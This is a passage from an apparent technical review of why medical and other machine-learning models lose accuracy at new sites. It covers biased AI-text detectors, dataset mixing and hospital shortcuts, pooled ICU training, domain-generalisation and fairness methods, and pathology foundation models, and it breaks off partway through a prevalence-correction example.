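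*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

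To test the explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native. The share flagged fell to 11.8%, even though an AI had edited them. They also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the share flagged rose to 56.7%. The second result is weaker evidence, since some detectors may have correctly recognised ChatGPT's edits. The two sets of essays also differed in topic and in the writers' age, so language may not explain the whole gap. Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and note that most of the detectors used GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

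Later tests have produced very different rates. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after a native speaker edited them. Among manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the paper treats as human work, the share flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. Editing raised the share from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT and lowered it from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE. It should have lowered both if non-native style always made text look artificial. The study included no manuscripts by native writers and no AI-written ones, so a detector with no false alarms may simply flag very little.

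Current commercial AI-text detectors do much better on untouched human text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts (0.02%). It missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field, and the miss rate also varied strongly with the language model that rewrote them. A detector therefore faces a new distribution shift whenever a new language model comes out. Jiang, a researcher at the testing company ETS, describes detectors built specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, with in-distribution accuracy close to 100%.

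The low error rates depend on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false alarms per essay when only "AI" labels from Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, counted, but more when "mixed" labels were included. The risk also grows with the number of essays. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and its errors are independent, 4.9% of honest applicants who submit five will have at least one flagged. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin has reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words.

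Many second-language writers use AI to translate or correct their own work, and detectors may also flag them for this. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts with light AI edits, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Whether those flags are errors depends on the course's rules. More than 96% of the AI-labelled rewrites escaped both detectors after being processed to sound human, so students who set out to cheat may be harder to catch than those who only used AI to correct their grammar.

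A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the passage a student copied, but an AI detector returns only a label and a score, which neither teacher nor student can check. A school can still estimate the detector's false-alarm rate by running it on essays its students wrote before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The school would need enough essays from second-language writers, and the estimate would be less reliable if the school's mix of students had changed since then.

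## Does more data, or more varied data, close the gap?

When a model fails somewhere new, its developers often propose collecting more data. Mor and Dardeck, for example, considered training-set size the most important factor in detecting learning disorders from handwriting. Most projects soon run out of records from their own site and turn to other hospitals or schools. The new records change the make-up of the training set as well as its size, so a gain from the larger size can hide a loss from the different make-up.

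### What a learning curve measures

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples, n. It often has roughly the form

error(n) ≈ a + b / nᶜ,

where a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b and c describe how fast the rest shrinks. If c is 0.5, four times as much data halves the part of the error above a. The word error rate of the speech recogniser Whisper, which halved with every sixteenfold increase in training speech, corresponds to a c of about 0.25.

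Many medical datasets are small enough that adding more data would still reduce a model's errors. *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms* (2026) compared models that outline the arteries of the heart in X-ray images. Every model was still improving at the largest training set, and the best model needed half the training images to match what most of the others achieved with all of them.

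Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, point out that such curves assume the training and test data come from the same unchanging source. The floor *a* therefore applies only to that source, and the curve may level off at a higher error for patients elsewhere.

In practice, it is hard to tell a lack of data from a lack of variety. The angiogram researchers also trained models with one hospital left out at a time, then tested them on that hospital. But leaving out a hospital changed the number of training images, so they could not say whether a drop in performance came from the unfamiliar hospital or the smaller training set.

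### Adding a more distant source

Shen and colleagues describe what happens when a developer uses up one source and then starts on another. Let δ be a measure of how far the training data are from the target population, with 0 meaning that the two have the same distribution. Suppose a developer has 500 records at a distance of 0.1 from the target and adds 4,500 records at a distance of 0.4. If distances add linearly, the combined dataset has a distance of

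(500/5,000) × 0.1 + (4,500/5,000) × 0.4 = 0.37.

The dataset is ten times as large, but it now resembles the target much less than the first 500 records did.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real distances do not combine this simply. For the family of measures they use, the mixture's true distance from the target can be smaller than the weighted average, but not larger. If the patients at one hospital are younger than the target population and those at another are older, the two groups together may resemble the target better than either does alone. Shen and colleagues prove that adding a source increases the distance if that source is further from the target than the resulting mixture is, by a margin large enough to offset this effect. A greater distance raises the theoretical limit on a model's error, but not necessarily the error itself.

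Whether extra records help depends on how many good ones the developer already has. Suppose, for illustration, that a model loses 2/√n of AUROC because it has only n records, and another 0.1 × δ because its training data differ from the target, where δ measures that difference.

| Training data | Loss from limited size | Loss from distance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 close records | 0.089 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
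| 500 close and 4,500 distant | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.065 |
| 5,000 close records | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| 5,000 close and 45,000 distant | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

Adding the distant records helps the developer who has 500 close records but slightly hurts the one who has 5,000, although both end up with the same mixture.

### Choosing which hospital to add

Shen and colleagues tested these ideas on eICU, a database of intensive-care records from 208 US hospitals. They took the 12 largest hospitals, drew 1,500 training records and 400 test records from each, and trained models to predict which patients would die. The models were logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's measurements in chronological order.

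Training on one hospital and testing on another usually lowered the AUROC. Training on hospital 199 instead of the test hospital's own data lowered it by about 0.04 at hospital 338 but raised it by 0.06 at hospital 73. Hospital 73 had a mortality of only 1.9%, so its training set contained about 28 deaths, which may have been too few for a model to learn from. Its test set contained only about eight deaths, so the gain of 0.06 is very uncertain.

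Adding a second hospital's records to the first's also had mixed results. Data from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

To predict which additions would help, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. For each record from the training hospital, the classifier estimated the probability that it came from there, and the average of these probabilities is the pair's score. A score near 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell the hospitals apart, and a score near 1 means that they differ clearly. The higher the score, the more AUROC a model tended to lose between the two hospitals (correlation −0.30). Differences in age, sex, race and mortality did not significantly predict the loss. The correlation was the same with and without the labels, so a hospital could calculate the score before it has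 any diagnoses. But the score is only a rough guide, because it accounts for about 9% of the variation in AUROC loss between pairs of hospitals.

The researchers then used the score to choose three hospitals to add, keeping the number of added records constant. The table shows the results for hospital 199 with logistic regression.

| Training data | AUROC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
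| With the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture from all hospitals | 0.842 |
| With the three furthest hospitals | 0.826 |

The article labels both 0.855 and 0.826 as the result for the "worst three", but the preceding sentence makes clear that the closest hospitals did best. This order fits the mixture argument, though the differences are small. If mortality at hospital 199 was between 5% and 10%, as at most of the others, 400 test patients would include only 20 to 40 deaths, and chance could produce gaps of this size. The recurrent network was also less sensitive to the choice of source. For hospital 443, its AUROC rose slightly even with the three furthest hospitals.

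A better overall AUROC did not guarantee better results for every group of patients. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443, but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the drop at hospital 199, and small samples may also explain the gain at hospital 443.

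### How a merged dataset creates a shortcut

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding data from the hospital where a model will be tested often does not help. The mixture argument suggests that it always should, because it brings the training data closer to the test data. They used four public chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and PadChest, which comes from a hospital in Spain. For nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one model on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one. They tested both models on new patients from the two collections together.

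Compton and colleagues divided patients into four groups, the cases and the non-cases at each hospital, and recorded each model's accuracy in its worst group. In 47 of 108 settings (43%), this accuracy was lower for the model trained on both hospitals than for the model trained on one. When they cut the combined dataset to the size of the single-hospital dataset, the share rose to 51%, so the larger dataset had offset some of the harm from adding a second hospital.

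Their explanation is that merging datasets lets a model use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut to the diagnosis, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model did. In MIMIC-CXR, 6.8% of X-rays are labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in the NIH data, so in the merged data an X-ray from MIMIC-CXR has about 5.5 times the odds of being labelled as pneumonia as one from the NIH.

Suppose the shadows on an X-ray raise the odds of pneumonia tenfold. By Bayes' rule, the patient's risk is 42% if the X-ray comes from MIMIC-CXR and 12% if it comes from the NIH. With a threshold of 20%, a model that takes the hospital into account flags the first patient but not the second, although their lungs look the same. Both risks are correct for their hospitals, and using them improves the model's average accuracy. However, the model misses more cases at the hospital where pneumonia is rare and raises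 more false alarms at the one where it is common. At a third hospital, its estimate would depend partly on which training hospital's images the X-ray resembled.

A network could tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre. The pattern of errors suggests that disease models also use differences between hospitals, though the network's accuracy alone does not prove it. In 37 of the 47 settings where results got worse, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing from the hospital would give the right answer and fell in the groups where it would give the wrong one.

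Adding data from a second hospital almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart, but it seldom helped with pneumonia and often made detection worse. Compton and colleagues suggest that models rely more on which hospital an image came from when the disease itself is hard to see. The harm also tended to be greater when the disease was rarer in the added dataset than in the original one.

If the link between hospital and disease causes the harm, removing that link should help. Compton and colleagues tested this by discarding non-cases from the hospital with the lower prevalence until its prevalence matched the other's. This raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings, which supports their explanation. But training on the balanced pair of hospitals did better than training on the single hospital in only 33 of them. Some signal of the hospital may have remained, and discarding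 records also leaves less data to train on.

These figures depend on the threshold. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for an enlarged heart and 0.16 for pneumonia, so most models misclassified most of their worst group. This typically happens when the disease is rare and a model flags only people with a predicted risk above 50%. A lower threshold, or a separate one for each hospital, might have changed the 43% figure. The study therefore shows that merging can shift errors onto particular groups, but not that it makes models worse at ranking patients.

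The same problem can arise within one hospital. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in PadChest, whose images come from two scanners. Each scanner supplied about half the test images, but 74 of the 77 collapsed-lung cases came from the Philips scanner. The network trained on images from both scanners reached an AUROC of 0.796 on the full test set but only 0.636 on the Philips images. Ranking images only by scanner, with every Philips image above every image from the other, would have scored about 0.73, so the scanner could account for most of the apparent performance.

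Sourget and colleagues conclude that adding the second scanner led to shortcut learning, but the evidence that it harmed the model is weak. On Philips images, the network trained on both scanners did slightly better than the one trained on Philips alone (0.636 against 0.607). It did worse on images from the other scanner, but the test data contained only three cases from that scanner.

They also asked whether a measure of diversity could help a developer choose training data. One of their measures, the Vendi Score, roughly counts the distinct kinds of image in a dataset. Measures like this, based only on the training images or on patients' recorded traits, had little relation to the AUROC. A measure of distance between the training and test images was more closely related to it. They compared only five versions of the dataset, so this evidence is tentative, but it agrees with Shen and colleagues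 that closeness to the target matters more than variety alone.

### Four intensive-care datasets

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, ran one of the fullest tests of pooled training, the training of one model on combined data from several sites. They converted 334,812 intensive-care stays to a common format, using data from one hospital each in Amsterdam, Switzerland and Boston and from the 208 US hospitals in eICU. After exclusions, 311,400 stays remained.

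Neural networks used 52 features, mainly vital signs and laboratory tests, to predict death in intensive care, acute kidney injury within six hours, and sepsis within six hours. For each test site, the researchers compared networks trained on one outside dataset, the three outside datasets pooled, the site's own data, and all four datasets together. The table gives AUROCs for a recurrent network, one of the three network types they tried.

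| Outcome and test site | One outside dataset | Three outside datasets pooled | Site's own data | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Amsterdam | 0.753 to 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.842 |
| Death, Switzerland | 0.746 to 0.808 | 0.785 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Death, 208 US hospitals | 0.730 to 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Death, Boston | 0.756 to 0.848 | 0.839 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Kidney injury, Amsterdam | 0.704 to 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.899 |
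| Kidney injury, Switzerland | 0.645 to 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Kidney injury, 208 US hospitals | 0.640 to 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| Kidney injury, Boston | 0.641 to 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| Sepsis, Amsterdam | 0.697 to 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.808 |
| Sepsis, Switzerland | 0.672 to 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Sepsis, 208 US hospitals | 0.597 to 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
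| Sepsis, Boston | 0.657 to 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.816 | 0.831 |

The largest loss was for a kidney-injury model whose AUROC fell from 0.885 in Amsterdam to 0.675 in the 208 US hospitals. Averaged over the 12 rows, a model trained on one outside dataset scored about 0.09 lower than a model trained on the site's own data. The pooled models scored about 0.045 lower, so pooling closed roughly half the gap.

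Rockenschaub and colleagues describe pooled training as about equal to the best single source. It beat the best source in six of the 12 comparisons, including all four for sepsis, and did worse in the other six, including all four for kidney injury. Matching the best source is useful because a new site without labelled data cannot tell which source is best for it. For kidney injury at the US hospitals, results ranged from 0.640 to 0.842 depending on the source.

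Pooling datasets can also make a model perform worse than training on one good source alone. On kidney injury at the 208 US hospitals, a model trained on the Boston data alone scored 0.842, and adding the two European datasets lowered this to 0.804. The European datasets may have been too different to help, which would fit the mixture argument.

Comparing an imported model with a local one distinguishes a hard population from a badly suited model. The sepsis model from the 208 US hospitals scored 0.741 at home and 0.764 in Boston, but a model trained in Boston scored 0.816 on the same patients. The imported model was therefore well below what was possible there, even though its score hadn't dropped. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend that researchers report a local model's score alongside any external validation, if they have enough data to train one.

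Outside data helped most at a site with few cases of its own. Amsterdam had only 764 stays with sepsis, and adding the other three datasets to its own raised the AUROC from 0.753 to 0.808. For kidney injury in Switzerland, models trained on outside data reached an AUROC of at most 0.709, compared with 0.826 for local data. The definition of kidney injury depends partly on urine output, which the Swiss hospital recorded differently from the others, so part of this gap may come from differences in the records rather than in the patients.

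The pooled models often overestimated risk, even where they ranked patients well. The researchers had recalibrated every model on patients from its training sites, but that calibration does not carry over to a site with a different prevalence. Mortality was 15.8% in Amsterdam and 5.5% in the 208 US hospitals, and the share of stays with kidney injury ranged from 18.6% to 41.7%. *ActiTect*, which uses movement sensors to screen for a sleep disorder, had a similar problem. Its pooled model ranked people in new cohorts about as well as its single-centre model did, but its balanced accuracy was slightly lower.

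Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training algorithms designed to make models transfer better. Three penalise differences between training sites in the model's internal representations (CORAL), its errors (VREx) or the gradients used to update it (Fishr). MLDG treats some of the training sites as new during training, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the sites where the model does worst.

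None of the five algorithms consistently beat ordinary pooled training. VREx produced the largest gain, raising the AUROC for kidney injury in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the AUROC on the same task by 0.05 to 0.15 at the other three sites. GroupDRO was the only one that never did significantly worse than ordinary training, and it did significantly better in two of 12 tests. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that three training datasets may be too few for an algorithm to work out which patterns are stable, so these results do not rule out a benefit from training on more datasets.

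### More sites or more records?

The pooled models in that study had both more sites and more records than most of the single-source models, so their advantage could have come from either. A simple calculation shows why the two are not interchangeable. Suppose the right weight for some sign of disease varies between hospitals with variance τ². A developer estimates the average weight from n records spread evenly over k hospitals, and differences between patients add noise with variance σ². If the developer then uses this average at a new hospital, the expected squared error in the weight is

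τ² + τ²/k + σ²/n.

More records shrink only the last term. The middle term is there because the training hospitals may be unusual, so it shrinks as more hospitals are added. The first term is the new hospital's own departure from the average, and data collected elsewhere cannot shrink it. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 3,000, the errors are as follows.

| Hospitals | Records in total | Expected squared error |
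|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 60,000 | 2.05 |
| 12 | 6,000 | 1.58 |
| 12 | 60,000 | 1.13 |

In this example, 6,000 records from 12 hospitals are more useful than 60,000 from one. The calculation assumes that the new hospital is of the same general kind as the others and that the model cannot use the hospital as a shortcut. It also leaves out the main benefit that Rockenschaub and colleagues see in adding sites, which is a better chance that at least one closely resembles the new hospital.

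Several studies have found that adding hospitals helps less as their number grows. *Exploring the limits of localization* predicted kidney injury with models trained on 1 to 23 hospitals, using 100 random selections of hospitals for each number. The AUROC kept rising up to 23 hospitals, but about half of the total increase came with the first four. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) used federated learning, in which sites share model weights instead of patient records. The gain in AUROC at outside clinics grew from 0.041 with three sites to 0.097 with 50.

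In *Generalizable machine learning models for rapid antimicrobial resistance prediction*, models trained on three hospitals did better at a fourth than models trained on one, by an average of 11% on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. But at a hospital already in the training data, a model trained on a single hospital was sometimes better. Studies like this one add records when they add hospitals, so the gains cannot be attributed to variety alone.

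Only a few experiments have kept the amount of data fixed, and their results are modest. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) trained a model to trace nerve pathways in brain scans, using 20 people from either one site or six. On a scale where 100 is perfect overlap with the correct pathways, the six-site model scored 64.5 and the one-site model 62.7. The advantage was almost the same for test subjects from the single training site (63.7 against 62.0) as for those from the other five (64.9 against 63.1). Variety seems to have made the model slightly better everywhere without changing how well it transferred.

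In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on one or two collections of retinal photographs and tested them on another. Pooling two collections did not meet the criterion for improvement set beforehand, which was an AUROC at least 0.02 above the average of the two single sources, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Networks trained on the pool had an AUROC 0.034 higher than those trained on the poorer source, so pooling protected against a bad choice, but they did not outperform those trained on the better one. Cutting the pool to the size of a single dataset did not lower the AUROC, so in this case the number of images was not the limiting factor. On one test collection, the networks performed at chance however they were trained, with AUROCs between 0.493 and 0.495.

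The clearest benefit of variety at a fixed size comes from outside medicine. *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026) trained models of the same size, with the same total computation, on one to 20 sources of numerical data, such as measurements of road traffic and river flow. Models trained on one source did well on that source and poorly elsewhere. With more sources, performance improved on systems absent from the training data, even in new disciplines, and stayed almost as good on systems in the training data. Two glaucoma collections or six MRI sites may be too few to show this effect, or medical sites may differ in ways that other sites do not help to predict.

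For handwriting, speech and student records, no published experiment appears to have varied the number of languages or countries while keeping the number of records fixed. The closest result is from Girish and colleagues, whose speech models for dementia did slightly better on an unseen language after training on three languages than on two. Adding the third language also increased the number of recordings, so the small gain may not be due to variety.

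More varied data cannot help when the label depends on local rules. This is the case for the Dynamic Criticality Index, which predicts whether a child will be in intensive care. Patel and colleagues, who tested the index, note that an earlier model also improved when its developers retrained it locally, though by much less. That model predicted death, which, unlike admission to intensive care, means the same thing in every hospital.

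### What outside data are worth to a site with its own

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) estimated how many local patients with labelled records a hospital would need to train a model that matches one trained on data from elsewhere. They used nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China, covering 400,000 patients, and predicted kidney injury, failing circulation and two blood measurements. For each database, they trained models on growing samples of local patients, starting with 25, until the local model matched the outside one.

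The study found that the best approach depends on how many local patients a hospital has. With very few, the hospital does best to use the outside model as it is; with more, to adjust that model to its own patients; and with enough, to ignore the outside data and train its own model. For five of the six main databases, the outside data were worth about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once a hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 of its own.

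Other studies agree on the pattern but put the crossing point at different sizes:

- Bohlen and colleagues, who had a single outside hospital, found that its data stopped helping after a few thousand local patients at most.
- *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three kinds of network on four transfers between datasets. In ten of the 12 comparisons, a network trained on 10% or less of the new site's training data already did better than the imported one.
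- *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) found that models trained at two other institutions generally beat a local model when local data were scarcest. The crossing point varied with the institution and with the measure of performance.

Outside data helped least at the sites that differed most from where the data were collected. When Londschien and colleagues predicted the two blood measurements at a children's hospital in China, data from adult patients in Europe and the United States helped only as much as data from about 100 local patients. A children's hospital with a few hundred records would therefore gain more from using its own records than from using a model trained on hundreds of thousands of adults.

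Collecting still more outside data brings diminishing returns. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, Burger and colleagues trained a model on 650,000 stays from several countries. Londschien and colleagues report that Burger's team found that quadrupling the outside data improved performance about as much as doubling the local data. At that rate, a hospital with 5,000 patients could benefit about as much from adding 5,000 more of its own as from expanding the outside collection from 650,000 to 2.6 million stays.

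## Can training methods or local adjustment close the gap?

Developers have tried to improve models for new sites without collecting much more data. Some change how the model learns, and others start from a large pretrained model, but these training methods have so far brought small and inconsistent gains. A new site can also adjust a finished model to its own patients. This local adjustment has better evidence, but most forms of it need labelled local records.

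### Training for the worst group

Whereas ordinary training minimises the average penalty, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the penalty of the group that fares worst. If θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ for the penalty on one example and n_g for the number of examples in group g, ordinary training looks for

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

and group DRO looks for

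min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The program gives more weight to any group whose penalty is high. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for the people it later screens.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) often fails in large networks. Such a network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves little error in any group for the method to reduce. Group DRO helped much more when they stopped training before the network fitted the data this closely. The table gives accuracy in the worst group of the test data.

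| Task | Full training, ordinary | Full training, group DRO | Stopped early, ordinary | Stopped early, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by at most three percentage points. The rarest group in the bird data, waterbirds against a land background, made up 56 of the 4,795 training examples.

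These tests used the same groups as the training data. If the groups are hospitals, group DRO protects against any new mixture of those hospitals' patients, because a model's average penalty on a mixture cannot exceed its penalty on the worst hospital. This protection does not extend to a new hospital with an unfamiliar scanner, because its data are not such a mixture.

### Algorithms for unseen sites

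Other algorithms look for features that are stable across the training sites, in the hope that they will also be stable at a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such algorithms, including group DRO, with ordinary pooled training. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, each on all but one of a collection's domains, and tested them on the domain left out.

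Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains. The eight algorithms averaged between 65.5% (group DRO) and 67.2%. None beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three methods the researchers used to choose each algorithm's settings.

The way researchers chose the settings strongly affected results on a collection of digit images, coloured so that the link between colour and label changed from one domain to another. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain, scored 51.8% when they chose its settings on the training domains, compared with 52.0% for ordinary training. When they used labelled data from the domain held out for testing to choose the settings, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could therefore ignore the colour, but only when its settings were chosen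 using labelled data that a new site usually lacks.

Ordinary training did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier studies and varied the training images. They describe this variation as a way of removing features. For example, a network that sees the same object in many colours learns to rely less on colour. The benchmarks may also have favoured ordinary training, because shortcuts learned in training still work on many of them.

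Later work has not overturned the result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a better-tuned version of ordinary training that beat all recent algorithms on DomainBed, and it attributes this finding to assumptions about what changes between domains. If P(y | x) is the same at every site, a flexible model trained on pooled data can learn it directly, so a special algorithm adds little.

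Training algorithms meant to close the gap have had mixed results in medicine. None of the five tested in intensive care consistently beat pooled training. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a more favourable test of six algorithms on scans from unfamiliar machines. The best, Fish, graded the aggressiveness of prostate cancer with an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.613 for ordinary training. The gain is statistically significant, but choosing the best of six algorithms probably exaggerates it, and 0.678 is still too low for most screening.

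Removing a known difference between sites may work better than relying on an algorithm to find it. Mammography machines from different manufacturers produce images that differ in brightness and contrast. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the grey levels of the breast, ignoring the black background, to match a common reference. Models trained this way classified breast density significantly better on two outside collections than models trained with two general-purpose algorithms. The method cannot correct differences in the patients or the labels.

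The gap remains difficult to close for retinal photographs. Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta (2026), in *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments*, found that leading methods for training on a single source failed to generalise across collections of diabetic retinopathy images. A network that also incorporated expert knowledge did better. *A Text-Guided Lesion Mining Vision–Language Ordinal Classification Framework for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* reports an average accuracy of 58.6% when training on five collections and testing on a sixth, four percentage points above the best earlier figure. Assigning an exact grade is harder than deciding whom to refer, which was the task of the commercial systems in London.

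### Does a fairness correction survive the move?

Some of the same algorithms can reduce differences in error rates between groups of patients. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) to test whether such corrections last. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The models were used to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or no finding. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients a model missed.

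In Boston, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Two correction methods, group DRO and DANN, could close this gap while keeping AUROC similar. DANN trains a second network to predict a patient's group from the model's internal features, and trains the model to make that prediction fail.

However, among models for detecting X-rays without a finding, those with more equal error rates across groups had less equal calibration. For age groups, the correlation between the gap in error rates and the gap in calibration was −0.85. When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration.

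Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. Across 16 combinations of a finding and a demographic trait, models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere in five, while the link was positive but weak in three and stronger in eight. A correction made at the original hospital can therefore still help at a new site, but not reliably. Only one outside collection recorded race, so the results for race are less secure than those for age and sex.

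A model can also be fair where it was trained but unfair at a new site, because its errors increase more for one group than another. At Stanford, a model trained there to recognise X-rays without a finding wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Correcting the model at Stanford would not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap to correct.

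Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model in 42 tests on outside data. Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the model that was fairest on its original data. DANN, which is designed to hide this information, had the smallest average gap of the six training methods. The evidence for the selection rule is weaker than the preprint's p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test on 42 results per rule cannot produce a p-value that small, so the researchers probably ran it on their 1,000 random resamples of the results, which add no new hospitals. Yang and colleagues also warn against hiding a trait that affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

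### Large pretrained medical models

A foundation model is a large network that learns general features from a very large image collection, usually without diagnostic labels. Developers then train a small classifier on those features, which takes far fewer labelled images. Since the original collection may cover many hospitals, the features might depend less on any one hospital.

In pathology, the features that models extract from an image can still identify the hospital it came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index for tissue images. For each image, the index finds the 50 images with the most similar features and compares how many share its cancer type with how many share its medical centre. A value above 1 means that cancer type affects the similarity more than the centre does. Only one of the ten models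 tested, Virchow2, exceeded 1. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the centre from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the ten. When the models misclassified a cancer, the cause was often the image's similarity to others from the same centre.

In PathoROB, the later test of 20 models, scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Standardising tissue-stain colours and statistically removing differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) trains ten existing models further to make their features less dependent on the centre.

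The choice of model makes a large difference to how strongly features group by centre. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) scored this grouping from 0 (none) to 1 (complete separation). The model PLIP scored 0.686, while KEEP scored 0.028.

A model that encodes which hospital a slide came from does not necessarily use that information to make a diagnosis, so performance at new centres is the more important test. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* tested ten models on centres and scanners that their classifiers had not seen. The models remained good at detecting whether a slide contained a tumour, but lost accuracy when sorting small patches into several tissue types. Ordinary cross-validation had not revealed these losses because it mixed images from all centres.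 Virchow2 did best on the first task and, with UNI2-h, held up best on the second. These two models also had the highest robustness indices in the earlier test, so the index seems to be useful.

There is less evidence about retinal foundation models. *FunduSegmenter* adapts RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images, to outline the optic disc and the cup inside it, which doctors compare when they look for glaucoma. On unseen collections it did better on average than two specialised methods and slightly worse than a third. When the photographs were not cropped around the optic disc, its overlap with the reference outlines stayed at about 93%, while that of an older type of network fell from 88% to 73%. These results do not establish that RETFound screens well at new clinics, because outlining a visible structure is a different task from detecting disease.

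### Correcting for a different prevalence

A site can adjust a model without changing its features. The simplest adjustment assumes that only prevalence differs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease at the new site are then

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

Suppose a model trained at 10% prevalence gives someone a risk of 30%, and the new site's prevalence is 2%.

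1. The old odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429.
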